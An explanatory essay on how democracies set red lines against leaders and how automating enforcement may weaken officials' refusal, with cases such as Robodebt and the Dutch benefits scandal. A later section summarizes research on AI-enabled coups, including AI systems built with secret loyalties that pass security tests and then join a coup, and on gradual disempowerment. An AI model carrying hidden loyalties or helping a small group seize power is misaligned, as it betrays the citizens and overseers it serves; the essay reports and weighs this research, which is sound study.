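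Still, secrecy can't always be wrong. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German diplomat in occupied Copenhagen, leaked the plan to deport Denmark's Jews, and most of them escaped to Sweden. If he had protested openly, he would probably have lost his post and saved nobody. Secrecy is easier to justify when the harm is grave and no court, legislature or electorate can still stop it. But officials have to judge for themselves whether their country has reached that point, and they can be as divided about it as opposition parties are.

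## Can clear limits be set in advance?

Officials and citizens might disagree less about when to refuse if they agreed in advance which acts they would not accept. It can be much easier to judge whether a leader has done one particular thing than to judge where a country is heading, provided people have chosen the right kind of red line.

### Why "no gas" is easier to hold than "some gas"

The main powers in Europe did not use poison gas against each other's troops in the Second World War. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained this by saying that "no gas" was a uniquely simple rule. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Some governments might have preferred to allow gas only for defending forces, or only against soldiers. But enemies could not easily negotiate, so each would have had to guess which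 version the other had in mind. A limit of ten nuclear weapons would similarly raise the question of why not eleven. Schelling wrote that all-or-none distinctions have "a kind of virginity" that differences of degree lack.

A line should also be easy to see. In the Korean War, American planes did not bomb across the Yalu River, which was a natural barrier and a recognized border. It helps if people have agreed on the line before they need it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 gave each side a ready-made rule against using gas, to follow as long as the other did, although it could not force anyone to comply.

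These properties matter because Ada will resist only if she is more than 60 percent sure that Ben will. Suppose Ben resists 80 percent of the time when he thinks the government has broken a rule. If the rule is clear enough that he would recognize a breach 95 percent of the time, Ada can be 76 percent sure that he will resist. If the rule is vague and he would recognize a breach only 70 percent of the time, she can be only 56 percent sure, so she does not resist.

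Armies that refrained from using poison gas still had stocks of it for retaliation, whereas citizens have to organize their retaliation after the government crosses the line. A clear line alone therefore protects citizens less.

### Presidential term limits

Limits on how many terms a president can serve are among the clearest constitutional rules. Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, call such a limit a bright-line rule, because anyone can count the terms and tell when a president must leave. They surveyed 106 countries from 2000 to August 2018. About a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay. Outside the strongest democracies, about half did. The table covers 60 attempts, including six on behalf of a past or future president.

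| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Get a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the limit. Even China's government, which routinely violates its constitution's guarantee of free speech, amended the limit on Xi Jinping's terms rather than ignore it. This is good evidence that leaders find a clear rule harder to break openly than a vague one. But most of those who wanted to stay in office found a way to change the limit or get around it.

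Amendments failed fairly often because they gave opponents something definite to fight. Of the 15 that failed, popular resistance stopped 12, the president's own party stopped two, and a Colombian court stopped one. In other countries, courts were more likely to help the president, and they played some part in 30 percent of the successful attempts. New constitutions, court rulings and delayed elections worked in 13 of 14 cases, although presidents presumably chose the method they thought would work.

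Burkina Faso's presidential term limit held in 2014, after failing earlier. Blaise Compaoré had taken power in a coup in 1987, and the 1991 constitution allowed him two seven-year terms. Parliament scrapped the limit in 1997. A new limit of two five-year terms followed in 2000, but Compaoré successfully argued that it did not count his earlier terms, and he ran again in 2005 and 2010. When he sought another amendment in 2014, he seemed to have enough votes in parliament. But some of his prominent allies had formed an opposition party, and tens of thousands of people protested, some of whom burned down the parliament building. The army then forced him to resign. Enforcing the limit did not secure democracy for long, and soldiers seized power twice in 2022.

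Scaling back a proposal doesn't help a leader much once people have organized against the original. In Malawi, President Bakili Muluzi tried to abolish term limits in 2002 and fell three votes short in parliament. He then asked for only one extra term and did worse. By then, churches, business leaders and foreign donors had joined the opposition, and parties that had backed the first proposal refused to back the second.

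The two-thirds success rate probably makes term limits look weaker than they are, because presidents tend to try to stay in office when they expect to succeed. Jerry Rawlings, a former president of Ghana, admitted that he had wanted to stay but didn't try because he knew he would fail. Nobody can count how many other presidents decided against trying for the same reason.

Clear limits can also differ in how much a leader must give up to obey them. In *Constitutional End Games*, Dixon and Landau (2020) argue that presidents are more likely to obey a rule that makes them leave for a while than one that bars them for good, because they can hope to return. Their rivals gain strength in the meantime. The risk is that a president keeps control through a placeholder, as Vladimir Putin did while Dmitry Medvedev held Russia's presidency for four years. But placeholders are hard to control, and Rafael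 Correa's chosen successor in Ecuador restored the country's term limits.

### When each party can retaliate

A term limit restricts one person, but a party can still entrench itself legally, for example by redrawing electoral districts. Helmke, Kroeger and Paine (2021) argue in *Democracy by Deterrence* that parties sometimes pass up such chances because each fears the other will do the same once in power.

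In the version Grillo and colleagues summarize, two parties have an even chance of winning each election, but the party in office can tilt the rules to raise its own chance. They follow a trigger strategy like the one in Weingast's model, so once either party tilts the rules, both do so whenever they can from then on. This threat deters them only if neither party can tilt the rules very far and both can tilt them about equally.

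For a simple numerical case, suppose each term in office counts 80 percent as much as the one before it. A party with an even chance in every future election can then expect

0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + …) = 2

terms' worth of office. Suppose also that a feud over the rules harms each party as much as losing 5 percent of a term would, in every later term, which adds up to 0.2. The table shows what party A, now in office, can expect if it starts such a feud.

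| Chance of keeping office by tilting the rules | A's chance of winning the next election | A's chance in the long run | Value to A, after the cost of the feud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for A, 60% for B | 60% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% for A, 80% for B | 80% | 50% | 2.3 |
| 70% for A, 50% for B | 70% | 62.5% | 2.4 |

With both parties at 60 percent, A's head start fades within a few elections and the feud leaves it with less than the 2 it would get by holding back, so it holds back. At 80 percent, B could retaliate just as strongly, but A would stay ahead for so long that it gains by tilting the rules. A law that capped both parties at 60 percent would make A hold back again. If only A can tilt the rules, the same cap is not quite enough, because A would still get 2.06 by tilting them.

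This works only if the feud hurts both parties. Without that harm, set at 0.2, A would gain slightly by tilting the rules even when both parties are at 60 percent, because any time in office that B loses goes to A.

Helmke and colleagues apply the theory to the United States. The law there does not let a party target voters for their party affiliation, but it allows district maps that weaken urban voters' influence and identification rules that make voting harder for many poor and minority citizens. While these groups were divided between the two parties, these rules favored neither party much. As the groups sorted into parties, the same rules gave Republicans more room to tilt elections and less reason to fear retaliation. State-level data on the two parties' opportunities and behavior fit this account, but Helmke and colleagues do not rule out other explanations.

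In 2025 Texas redrew its congressional districts to gain Republican seats, and California's voters then replaced their independent commission's map with one designed to gain Democratic seats. The prospect of retaliation had not deterred Texas, perhaps partly because California's commission was a written limit that bound California but not Texas, which made a response slower and less certain.

Even a limit that starts out neutral may come to favor one party. Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, point out that every US state has two senators regardless of population, which favors Republicans now that rural voters mostly support them. Since the Senate confirms federal judges, the advantage extends to the courts. A rule that is hard to change protects people from whoever is in power, but it also preserves any advantage one party has come to gain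 from it.

### Tripwires for gradual change

A government that takes twenty small steps may never exceed a limit that applies to single acts. One remedy is to set a limit on the total decline. Suppose an organization investigates any country whose democracy score falls by at least 10 percent in a year. A country that loses 4 percent every year will never trigger an investigation, though it will have lost a third of its score after ten years. If the organization instead compares each score with the country's earlier peak, it will investigate in the third year.

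*Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (Kaufman, 2025) compares two rules for identifying countries in democratic decline, both based on V-Dem data. Kaufman and Haggard look for a statistically significant fall from a country's peak score for liberal democracy. Stokes looks for a decline of at least 10 percent in scores for accountability. The rules agree on 22 countries and disagree on only three: South Africa, Russia and Greece.

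That agreement is impressive for research, but a warning also has to come in time. The two lists give the same starting year for only eight of the 22 countries, and their dates for Benin are twelve years apart. Twelve of the 22 eventually became electoral autocracies, where elections continue but are not free and fair, and the other ten remained democracies. A warning based on either rule would be a good reason to look more closely, but not proof that a democracy was about to end.

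The experts behind these scores also disagree. They rate government censorship of the media from 0 to 4, and the standard deviation of their ratings for a typical country is just under 1 point, or almost 25 percent of the scale. On many other questions about free expression, association and elections, the standard deviation is around 20 percent of the scale.

Averaging the experts' ratings reduces the error. If eleven experts make independent errors with a standard deviation of 25 percent of the scale, the standard error of their average is 25/√11, or about 7.5 percent. With five experts it is about 11 percent. A country that slips by 3 percent of the scale in one year could therefore look unchanged, or much worse than it is. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because V-Dem adjusts for experts who grade harshly, and some disagreement cancels out when the same people rate a country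 year after year.

Averaging does nothing about errors that experts share. Each rating can be written as

rating = true level + shared error + individual error,

and adding more experts shrinks only the last term. If they all read the same alarming news coverage, they may all rate a country too low. Over the past decade, more objective measures, such as how often governing parties lose elections, have shown a much less clear decline than expert ratings. Perhaps the experts have become too gloomy, or perhaps leaders have turned to abuses that the objective measures miss.

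V-Dem publishes its scores once a year, while Bright Line Watch, a project run by American political scientists, surveys scholars about US democracy several times a year. The scholars' average rating fell from 67 out of 100 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, so the survey can register a sudden change quickly. But a rating can serve as a red line only if people expect each other to act on it, and nobody has agreed on what should happen if this one falls below 50. A government can also dismiss the raters as partisan professors.

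Lawyers can look for cumulative change more directly by reviewing laws together. Viktor Orbán's government often defended a Hungarian law by pointing to a similar one elsewhere in Europe. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele called the result a "Frankenstate," because parts that were harmless in their home countries became dangerous in combination. For example, a new retirement age for judges, a new way of choosing their replacements and a transfer of election disputes to their court might each pass review separately. Together they could let a government choose the judges who decide whether it won an election. Reviewers would need to ask who could still stop the government once all three laws were in force. Answering that takes judgment, so their conclusion will be easier to dispute than a count of presidential terms.

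### The European Union's experience

The European Union has tried to enforce limits on its own members. Article 7 of its founding treaty lets governments suspend a member's voting rights for a serious and persistent breach of values such as democracy and the rule of law. All the other governments must first agree that the breach exists. Four-fifths of them must agree even to declare a clear risk of a serious breach.

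The European Commission started Article 7 proceedings against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started them against Hungary in September 2018. Each country could veto sanctions against the other. The Commission closed the Polish case in 2024, after Law and Justice had lost power. Seven years after the Hungarian case began, ministers had held hearings but had not even voted on whether there was a clear risk of a serious breach. Article 7 has almost none of the features that made "no gas" work, because governments can argue endlessly about whether a breach is serious, and one ally can block the penalty.

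Withholding money has been easier. Since 2021, a qualified majority of governments (at least 55 percent of them, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population) has been able to suspend funds when rule-of-law violations threaten the EU's budget. In December 2022 they froze about 6.3 billion euros for Hungary. The Commission also held back other money until Hungary met specific conditions concerning its courts.

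Hungary changed its laws on the judiciary in 2023, and that December the Commission gave it access to about 10 billion euros. The decision came a day before a summit where Orbán was threatening to veto membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament sued, arguing that Hungary had not met the conditions. Orbán evidently conceded more to specific demands backed by money than he did under Article 7, but a leader with something else to bargain with may not have to meet such demands in full.

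### Stopping short, and getting away with it

A clear line also shows a leader how far they can safely go. In the twenty-slice example, citizens who promise to resist at the tenth slice may be giving up the first nine. By then they would have 55 left and, if their chances had declined steadily, a 12.5 percent chance of success. Resisting would be worth 6.9, less than its cost of 8, even if they were sure the leader would otherwise take everything. If they had been equally sure at the fifth slice, resisting then would have been worthwhile.

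One answer is to draw the line earlier. Another is that a shared line may make resistance more likely to succeed. At the tenth slice, citizens need only a 14.5 percent chance of success, so a small improvement would be enough. People who save mass resistance for a red line can still fight earlier measures in court, in parliament and at elections.

Drafting a stricter rule is less reliable. Niger's 1999 constitution banned any amendment to its presidential term limit. Instead of seeking an amendment, President Mamadou Tandja called a referendum in 2009 to give himself three more years in office. When the Constitutional Court ruled against him, he replaced the judges and governed by decree.

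An unenforced line may be worse than none if everyone learns from it that crossing is safe. Suppose Ada thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Ben resists 80 percent of breaches, and a 25 percent chance that he resists only 20 percent. She then expects him to resist the next breach with a probability of 65 percent, which is enough for her to join. If he lets one pass, she should lower that estimate to 46 percent, a calculation the leader can also make, and she will stay home the next time.

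This is a good reason not to announce limits that nobody is likely to enforce, but a weaker reason to announce none, because people also learn from abuses that go unanswered where no limit was set. The damage is not always permanent, either. People in Burkina Faso had let Compaoré past the limit twice, but by 2014, after 27 years of his rule, many were so tired of his maneuvers that his earlier successes seem to have counted against him.

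## What happens to refusal when enforcement is automated?

The people a leader orders to cross a limit are usually the first who can enforce it, by refusing. On October 8, 1989, the day before 70,000 people marched in Leipzig, East Germany's leaders ordered the Stasi, the secret police, to begin mass arrests under "Plan X." The local Stasi offices did not carry out the order. If software had been able to select and locate the people to be arrested, and machines had been able to detain them, far fewer officials would have been in a position to ignore the order.

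### Why rulers depend on other people's effort

An order to break up a protest passes from a president to a minister, a general, several commanders and finally hundreds of soldiers. Someone can refuse at each handover, and the people on either side will notice the refusal. Political scientists therefore treat repression as an agency problem, in which a leader needs agents whose interests differ from his own (Tyson 2018, *The Agency Problem Underlying Repression*). *Repressive agent defections* (Frugé 2019) starts from the fact that leaders cannot repress alone and their agents may shirk.

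Whether an agent obeys also depends on what the other agents do. In OpenGlobalRights' *Following orders*, the political scientist Yonatan Lupu imagines a soldier whose unit has orders to fire on a crowd. If everyone else fires, the regime will probably survive and may punish a soldier who refused. If nobody else fires, the regime may fall and its successor may try a soldier who fired. *Collective Action and Constraints on Repression at the Endgame*, by Tiberiu Dragu and Lupu, shows that repression becomes this kind of coordination game once dissent is strong enough to threaten the regime.

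Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, apply similar reasoning to officials in general. In their model, a ruler chooses a policy, and many administrators each decide how hard to work on it. Those who carry out an illegal policy risk prosecution or dismissal if the ruler loses power, and those who worked hardest face the worst penalties. But the ruler is more likely to stay in power if the others work hard, so each administrator's risk falls as her colleagues work harder.

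For a numerical version, let *e* be one administrator's effort, from 0 to 1, and let *m* be the average effort of all of them. Suppose her payoff from carrying out an illegal policy is

*e* − *e*²/2 − 3.125(1 − *m*)²*e*².

The first two terms are her reward for doing the job, which is highest at full effort. The last is the punishment she expects. Her best choice is then

*e* = 1 / (1 + 6.25(1 − *m*)²).

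The administrator's best choice is to match the others, whether they work at full effort or at 0.2. Both outcomes are equilibria, and there is a third, unstable one at 0.8. Suppose the ruler gets 10 from the illegal policy at full effort, 2 from it at an effort of 0.2, and 6 from a legal alternative that everyone carries out fully. He breaks the law if he expects full effort and obeys it if he expects an effort of 0.2, although the law and the penalties are the same in both cases. Dragu and Polborn conclude that well-known human rights laws can restrain a ruler by giving administrators a shared idea of which orders their colleagues will resist.

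Rulers try to prevent this. Lupu cites Saddam Hussein's multiple layers of security forces and a housing complex that Bashar al-Assad built for Syrian officers, which helped control what the officers heard.

### Automating part of the work

Dragu and Polborn's administrators are all human, but their example can also include software. Suppose software does half the work, always at full effort. Even an administrator who expects no effort from her human colleagues then expects average effort of 0.5, so her best choice is 0.39. If her colleagues reason the same way, average effort rises to about 0.7, and her best choice rises to 0.63. This continues until everyone works at full effort.

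With these payoffs, the foot-dragging equilibrium disappears once software does more than a fifth of the work. The exact share depends on the numbers, and the example leaves out conscience, which might keep some people from obeying however safe obeying was. But a ruler who needs his officials less is more likely to survive their disobedience, which makes disobeying riskier for each of them. Automation can therefore weaken resistance among officials who still have their jobs.

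### The arithmetic of refusal

Suppose an order takes 500 people to carry out, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. If software does most of the work and only ten people are needed, that chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent. Automation can therefore make a refusal much less likely even when the people still involved are just as principled.

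Replacing the last ten people with AI doesn't restore the larger number of independent decisions about whether to obey. Copies of one AI model share the same training and may all respond to an order in the same way. If they do, 500 copies amount to a single decision.

Human decisions aren't independent either. Suppose half of all orders look so routine that nobody refuses them, and each person has a 2 percent chance of refusing any other order. The average refusal rate is still 1 percent, but the chance that nobody refuses a given order rises from 0.7 to 50 percent. Leaders can make refusal rarer without automation by giving each step a legal form, so that it looks routine.

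| Who carries out the order | Chance that nobody refuses | Chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people, deciding independently | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| 500 people, when half of orders look routine | 50% | Practically zero |
| 10 people, deciding independently | 90% | Practically zero |
| 500 copies of one model, deciding alike | 99% | 1% |

The last column favors the copies in one respect. If one refusal among 500 people changes nothing, a small chance that every copy refuses may be worth more than near-certainty that one person will. Real copies would also receive different instructions and information, so they might not all make the same decision.

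A lone human refusal matters mainly because other people can see it. It can warn the public, or lead colleagues with slightly higher thresholds to refuse too, as in Granovetter's crowd. A ruler could test an order on an AI model in private and, if the model refused, reword the order or switch models. Testing an unlawful order on 500 soldiers would be much harder to keep secret.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen to objections when automation replaces officials' case-by-case work. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services claimed money back from people it thought it had overpaid in welfare benefits. It took their annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what they had reported for each two-week period. The Canberra Times reports that people who disputed a debt had to prove it wrong, sometimes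 with evidence that was impossible to collect.

An expert witness explained in The Conversation that averaging treats people as if they earned a steady income all year. Suppose a student earns 1,000 dollars every two weeks for half the year, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging gives him an income of 500 dollars in every two-week period. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, he appears to have been overpaid 250 dollars in each of the 13 periods when he claimed benefits. He would get a bill for 3,250 dollars even though he had reported everything correctly.

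Staff saw the problem before the scheme began. In the podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, the compliance officer Colleen Taylor recalls that she and her colleagues had always tried to avoid averaging. Once the scheme began, managers told them to stop checking the files the department already held. In early 2017 Taylor emailed the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, warning that people were misleading her about the scheme and that the government was raising debts that did not exist. Nothing changed, and Taylor resigned that July, according to The Canberra Times.

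An administrative tribunal also objected, repeatedly rejecting debts based on income averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But each ruling settled only one person's case, and the department kept averaging other people's income. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) later recommended publishing important first-level rulings such as these. If they had been easy to find, people with similar debts could have learned that others had won.

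Some officials also hid the problem. In 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled another department in 2015 while it was preparing the proposal for the cabinet, and that a second official had misled the government's ombudsman in 2017. A separate inquiry found that twelve current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. Campbell's breaches included creating a culture that kept staff from properly raising concerns, according to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*.

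The government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, and wrongly recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 of them, according to The New Daily (2023). Some families linked relatives' suicides to the debt notices. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, as a legal challenge reached the Federal Court. The court ruled the practice unlawful that month, and the government agreed to a 1.2 billion dollar settlement in 2020.

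Automation was only part of the cause. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists a manual program as the scheme's first phase, so officials were already applying the faulty method before the online system. The department had been following up about 20,000 discrepancies a year, and the online system let it follow up as many in a week. Employees also had far fewer occasions to look at a case and see that the debt was wrong.

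### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration, which also pays childcare benefits, used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that reviewers did not learn why an application had scored high, which gave them little basis for disagreeing with the model.

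Software helped choose whom to investigate, but people were responsible for the harshest part of the policy. Officials often demanded back a whole year's benefits, which could be tens of thousands of euros, from parents who had made a small mistake or had not paid their full share of the childcare costs.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the benefits office, wrote in an internal memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The national ombudsman criticized how the office had treated the same parents in August 2017. But the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayment rule until October 2019, so officials could say they were applying the law.

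Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pursuing the case. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry published a report called *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned a month later. By 2025 the state had recognized roughly 40,000 parents as victims.

Both governments were trying to recover public money, and neither weakened elections or courts to stay in office, so these scandals are not evidence that automation helps leaders dismantle democracy. They show that a faulty policy can harm many people for years even after insiders recognize the fault. Taylor and Palmen both objected through internal channels, where their superiors could ignore them. Courts, journalists and legislators eventually stopped the harm, and a leader pursuing executive aggrandizement tries to weaken these institutions first.

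### Police and immigration officers today

Governments now use AI in work that is closer to physical coercion. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave the software company Palantir a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officials choose whom to deport and keep track of who has left. In August, Britain's Home Office announced ten more vans with live facial recognition for seven police forces.

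ICE officers also use Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face with government photographs. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, told 404 Media in October 2025 that ICE considered a match definitive and that officers could ignore even a birth certificate if the app identified someone as a noncitizen. If his account is right, the officer still makes the arrest but has much less reason to question it.

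Governments that use these systems still need officers. The Department of Homeland Security said in January 2026 that ICE had grown from 10,000 to 22,000 officers and agents within a year. So far, AI has mainly changed how governments find and select people, while officers still detain them.

Finding opponents earlier can still reduce the opportunities for refusal, because soldiers are never ordered to fire on a crowd that doesn't form. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu model a government that uses repression to keep opponents from organizing. Digital technology helps both sides in the model, but on balance it increases abuse and makes the government more likely to prevent mobilization.

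### A coup with few supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the argument furthest in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Coups have always needed supporters, or at least soldiers and officials willing to go along, but Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI more capable than humans could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Davidson discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

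They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that others later use, such as military robots that pass every security test and then take part in a coup. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use its advantages in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power.

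Some soldiers and police held back during South Korea's self-coup attempt, whereas machines would have done exactly what the president ordered, which shows what such a group would gain from them. But the argument assumes that machines can do a soldier's job and that a leader can get them without alerting the legislature, the army or rival companies. It is a forecast about AI systems that governments do not yet have, so the cases from Australia and the Netherlands can neither confirm nor refute it.

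### Losing the check without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers, officials and soldiers. A government can't mistreat its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse particular orders. Both restraints weaken as AI takes over the work, and they can disappear without anyone planning a coup.

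They compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less reason to listen to them. A government funded largely by taxes on AI companies and protected by automated forces might still hold elections but have much less to lose by rolling back civil liberties.

Governments would have ordinary reasons for each step toward automated enforcement. AI systems can apply policies more consistently than officials do and may eventually be cheaper, and a country that refuses to automate may fall behind its rivals. Automation could therefore remove refusal as a check on government gradually, as salami tactics remove other checks. A ministry that replaces a tenth of its clerks to save money has not given anyone an unlawful order, so nobody has an obvious reason to resist. If an unlawful order comes years later, the people who would have refused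 it may no longer work there.

Kulveit and colleagues explain persuasively why states would come to depend less on people, but it is harder to say how far this would go. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters could also restrict automation while they still have power, and a government that fears rivals within its own ranks might hesitate to entrust its security to systems that a few engineers could alter.

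### How much was human refusal worth?

People have often obeyed terrible orders. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion of about 500 men told them to kill the Jews of Józefów, in occupied Poland, and offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it. The historian Christopher Browning found in *Ordinary Men* (1992) that only about a dozen stepped forward at first. More dropped out during the day, but the battalion still killed some 1,500 people. The initial refusals amounted to over 2 percent of the battalion, more than the 1 percent in the example, but saved nobody.

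Robodebt's staff also mostly complied. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions to the inquiry which said that frontline workers and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. This is a strong objection to treating human staff as a dependable safeguard, but a weaker argument that the safeguard has no value, because rulers have sometimes fallen or given up a plan when enough people refused. The ruler in Dragu and Polborn's model obeys the law because he expects foot-dragging, so the check can work without anyone visibly refusing.

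Automation can also make orders harder to deny than those a soldier hears on the radio, because software can log every instruction and who gave it. These records help only if a court or watchdog can still obtain them. The Australian government gave the Robodebt inquiry more than 958,000 documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But the inquiry began almost three years after the scheme stopped, and the anti-corruption commission found too little admissible evidence to refer either of the two officials for prosecution.

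A ruler can use the same records to catch disobedient officials. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) finds, using Russian data from 2017 and 2018, that officials who disagree with the regime sometimes allow protests when they can pass off their defiance as an inability to control the crowd. That excuse would be much less convincing if a system had recorded where the crowd was, what the official knew and which orders went out.

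The best argument for automation is that officials' discretion can hurt people as well as protect them. An officer who is free to ignore an unjust order may also be free to take a bribe or harass a minority. Kulveit and colleagues accept that automated government could bring less petty corruption and more efficient services, which could be a large improvement for someone whose main problem is a corrupt local official. But an automated system would apply a bad rule just as consistently as a good one, as happened to Australians whose income varied during the year.

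## How could a gradual transfer of state power to AI systems be noticed and limited?

Legislatures are unlikely to vote on whether AI should take over much of the state's coercive work. Ministries buy one system at a time, extend a pilot or grant an exception. Each decision looks like routine administration and, like other small steps, is hard to resist on its own.

### Five steps in a benefits office

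Suppose a benefits office brings in software over several years to help decide whose payments to suspend. The numbers in the table are per 1,000 suspensions.

| Step | What the software does | Suspensions a caseworker reviews | Caseworker hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarizes files | 1,000 | 667 |
| 2 | Scores claimants for risk of fraud, so caseworkers know whom to check | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 | Drafts suspension letters for a caseworker to sign | 1,000 | 50 |
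| 4 | Sends the letters unless a caseworker objects within two days | 100 | 5 |
| 5 | Suspends payments at once, with a right to appeal afterward | 0 | 0 |

Each step might have a sensible reason, such as a backlog or a staff shortage. But after step 5, a government could add a new ground for suspension, such as an arrest at a demonstration, and no caseworker would be able to refuse.

EU law clearly requires a public decision at step 4. Its data protection rules let people object to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless they have agreed to them or a law with safeguards allows them. In practice, a benefits office would need such a law. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, step 3 or even step 2 might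 need a law too. However, an old, broadly worded statute might be enough, and parliament would then not have to vote again.

American law focuses more on how the office treats the claimant. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it cuts off welfare, which would rule out step 5 for that kind of benefit. But an office could offer hearings and still let software make every initial decision. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comment on binding new rules but not on internal procedures, and an agency would probably describe the first three steps as internal procedures.

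### What public rules require, and whom they exempt

The EU's AI Act classifies software that helps decide who gets essential benefits as high-risk. Public bodies that use it must register it, assign people to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Software that only does preparatory work can be exempt from the high-risk category unless it profiles people, so step 1 would probably be exempt and step 2 would not.

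None of these duties requires a vote in parliament. The Act comes closest to requiring one for live facial recognition. Police can use it in public places only if national legislation allows it, only for listed purposes such as finding a kidnapped child, and normally only with approval from a judge or an independent authority. These limits cover only identification in real time, and it can be unclear whether a system counts as real-time. In March 2025 Hungary's parliament effectively banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Civil rights groups argued that this broke the Act, but their argument depended partly on how fast the system worked.

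The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so a government that wants to avoid the Act's requirements has a reason to give the work to an intelligence service.

In the US, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum requirements for federal agencies' use of AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include testing, human oversight and a way to appeal. But small pilots are exempt, an agency's chief AI officer can waive requirements, and the memorandum does not cover national security systems. A president can also replace the memorandum without asking Congress.

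Unlike the alternatives, public rules bind every supplier, so an agency cannot avoid them by buying from someone else.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, and most of these facts are undisputed.

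In the fall of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems, so it was inconsistent to threaten Anthropic with it while also treating Claude as essential. On February 27, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth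 announced the supply chain risk designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. She struck down the government-wide ban, the order to contractors and one designation. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

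In Washington, an appeals court upheld the other designation by 2 to 1 on September 25. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to rehear it by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted that it probably would in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

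### How much a supplier's terms can do

A contract offers little protection when the customer's use of the model is secret. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing its terms or shutting the model off. Small steps are also hard to catch, because whether surveillance counts as "mass" is a matter of degree, and a supplier that sees none of the searches can't tell when they add up to mass surveillance.

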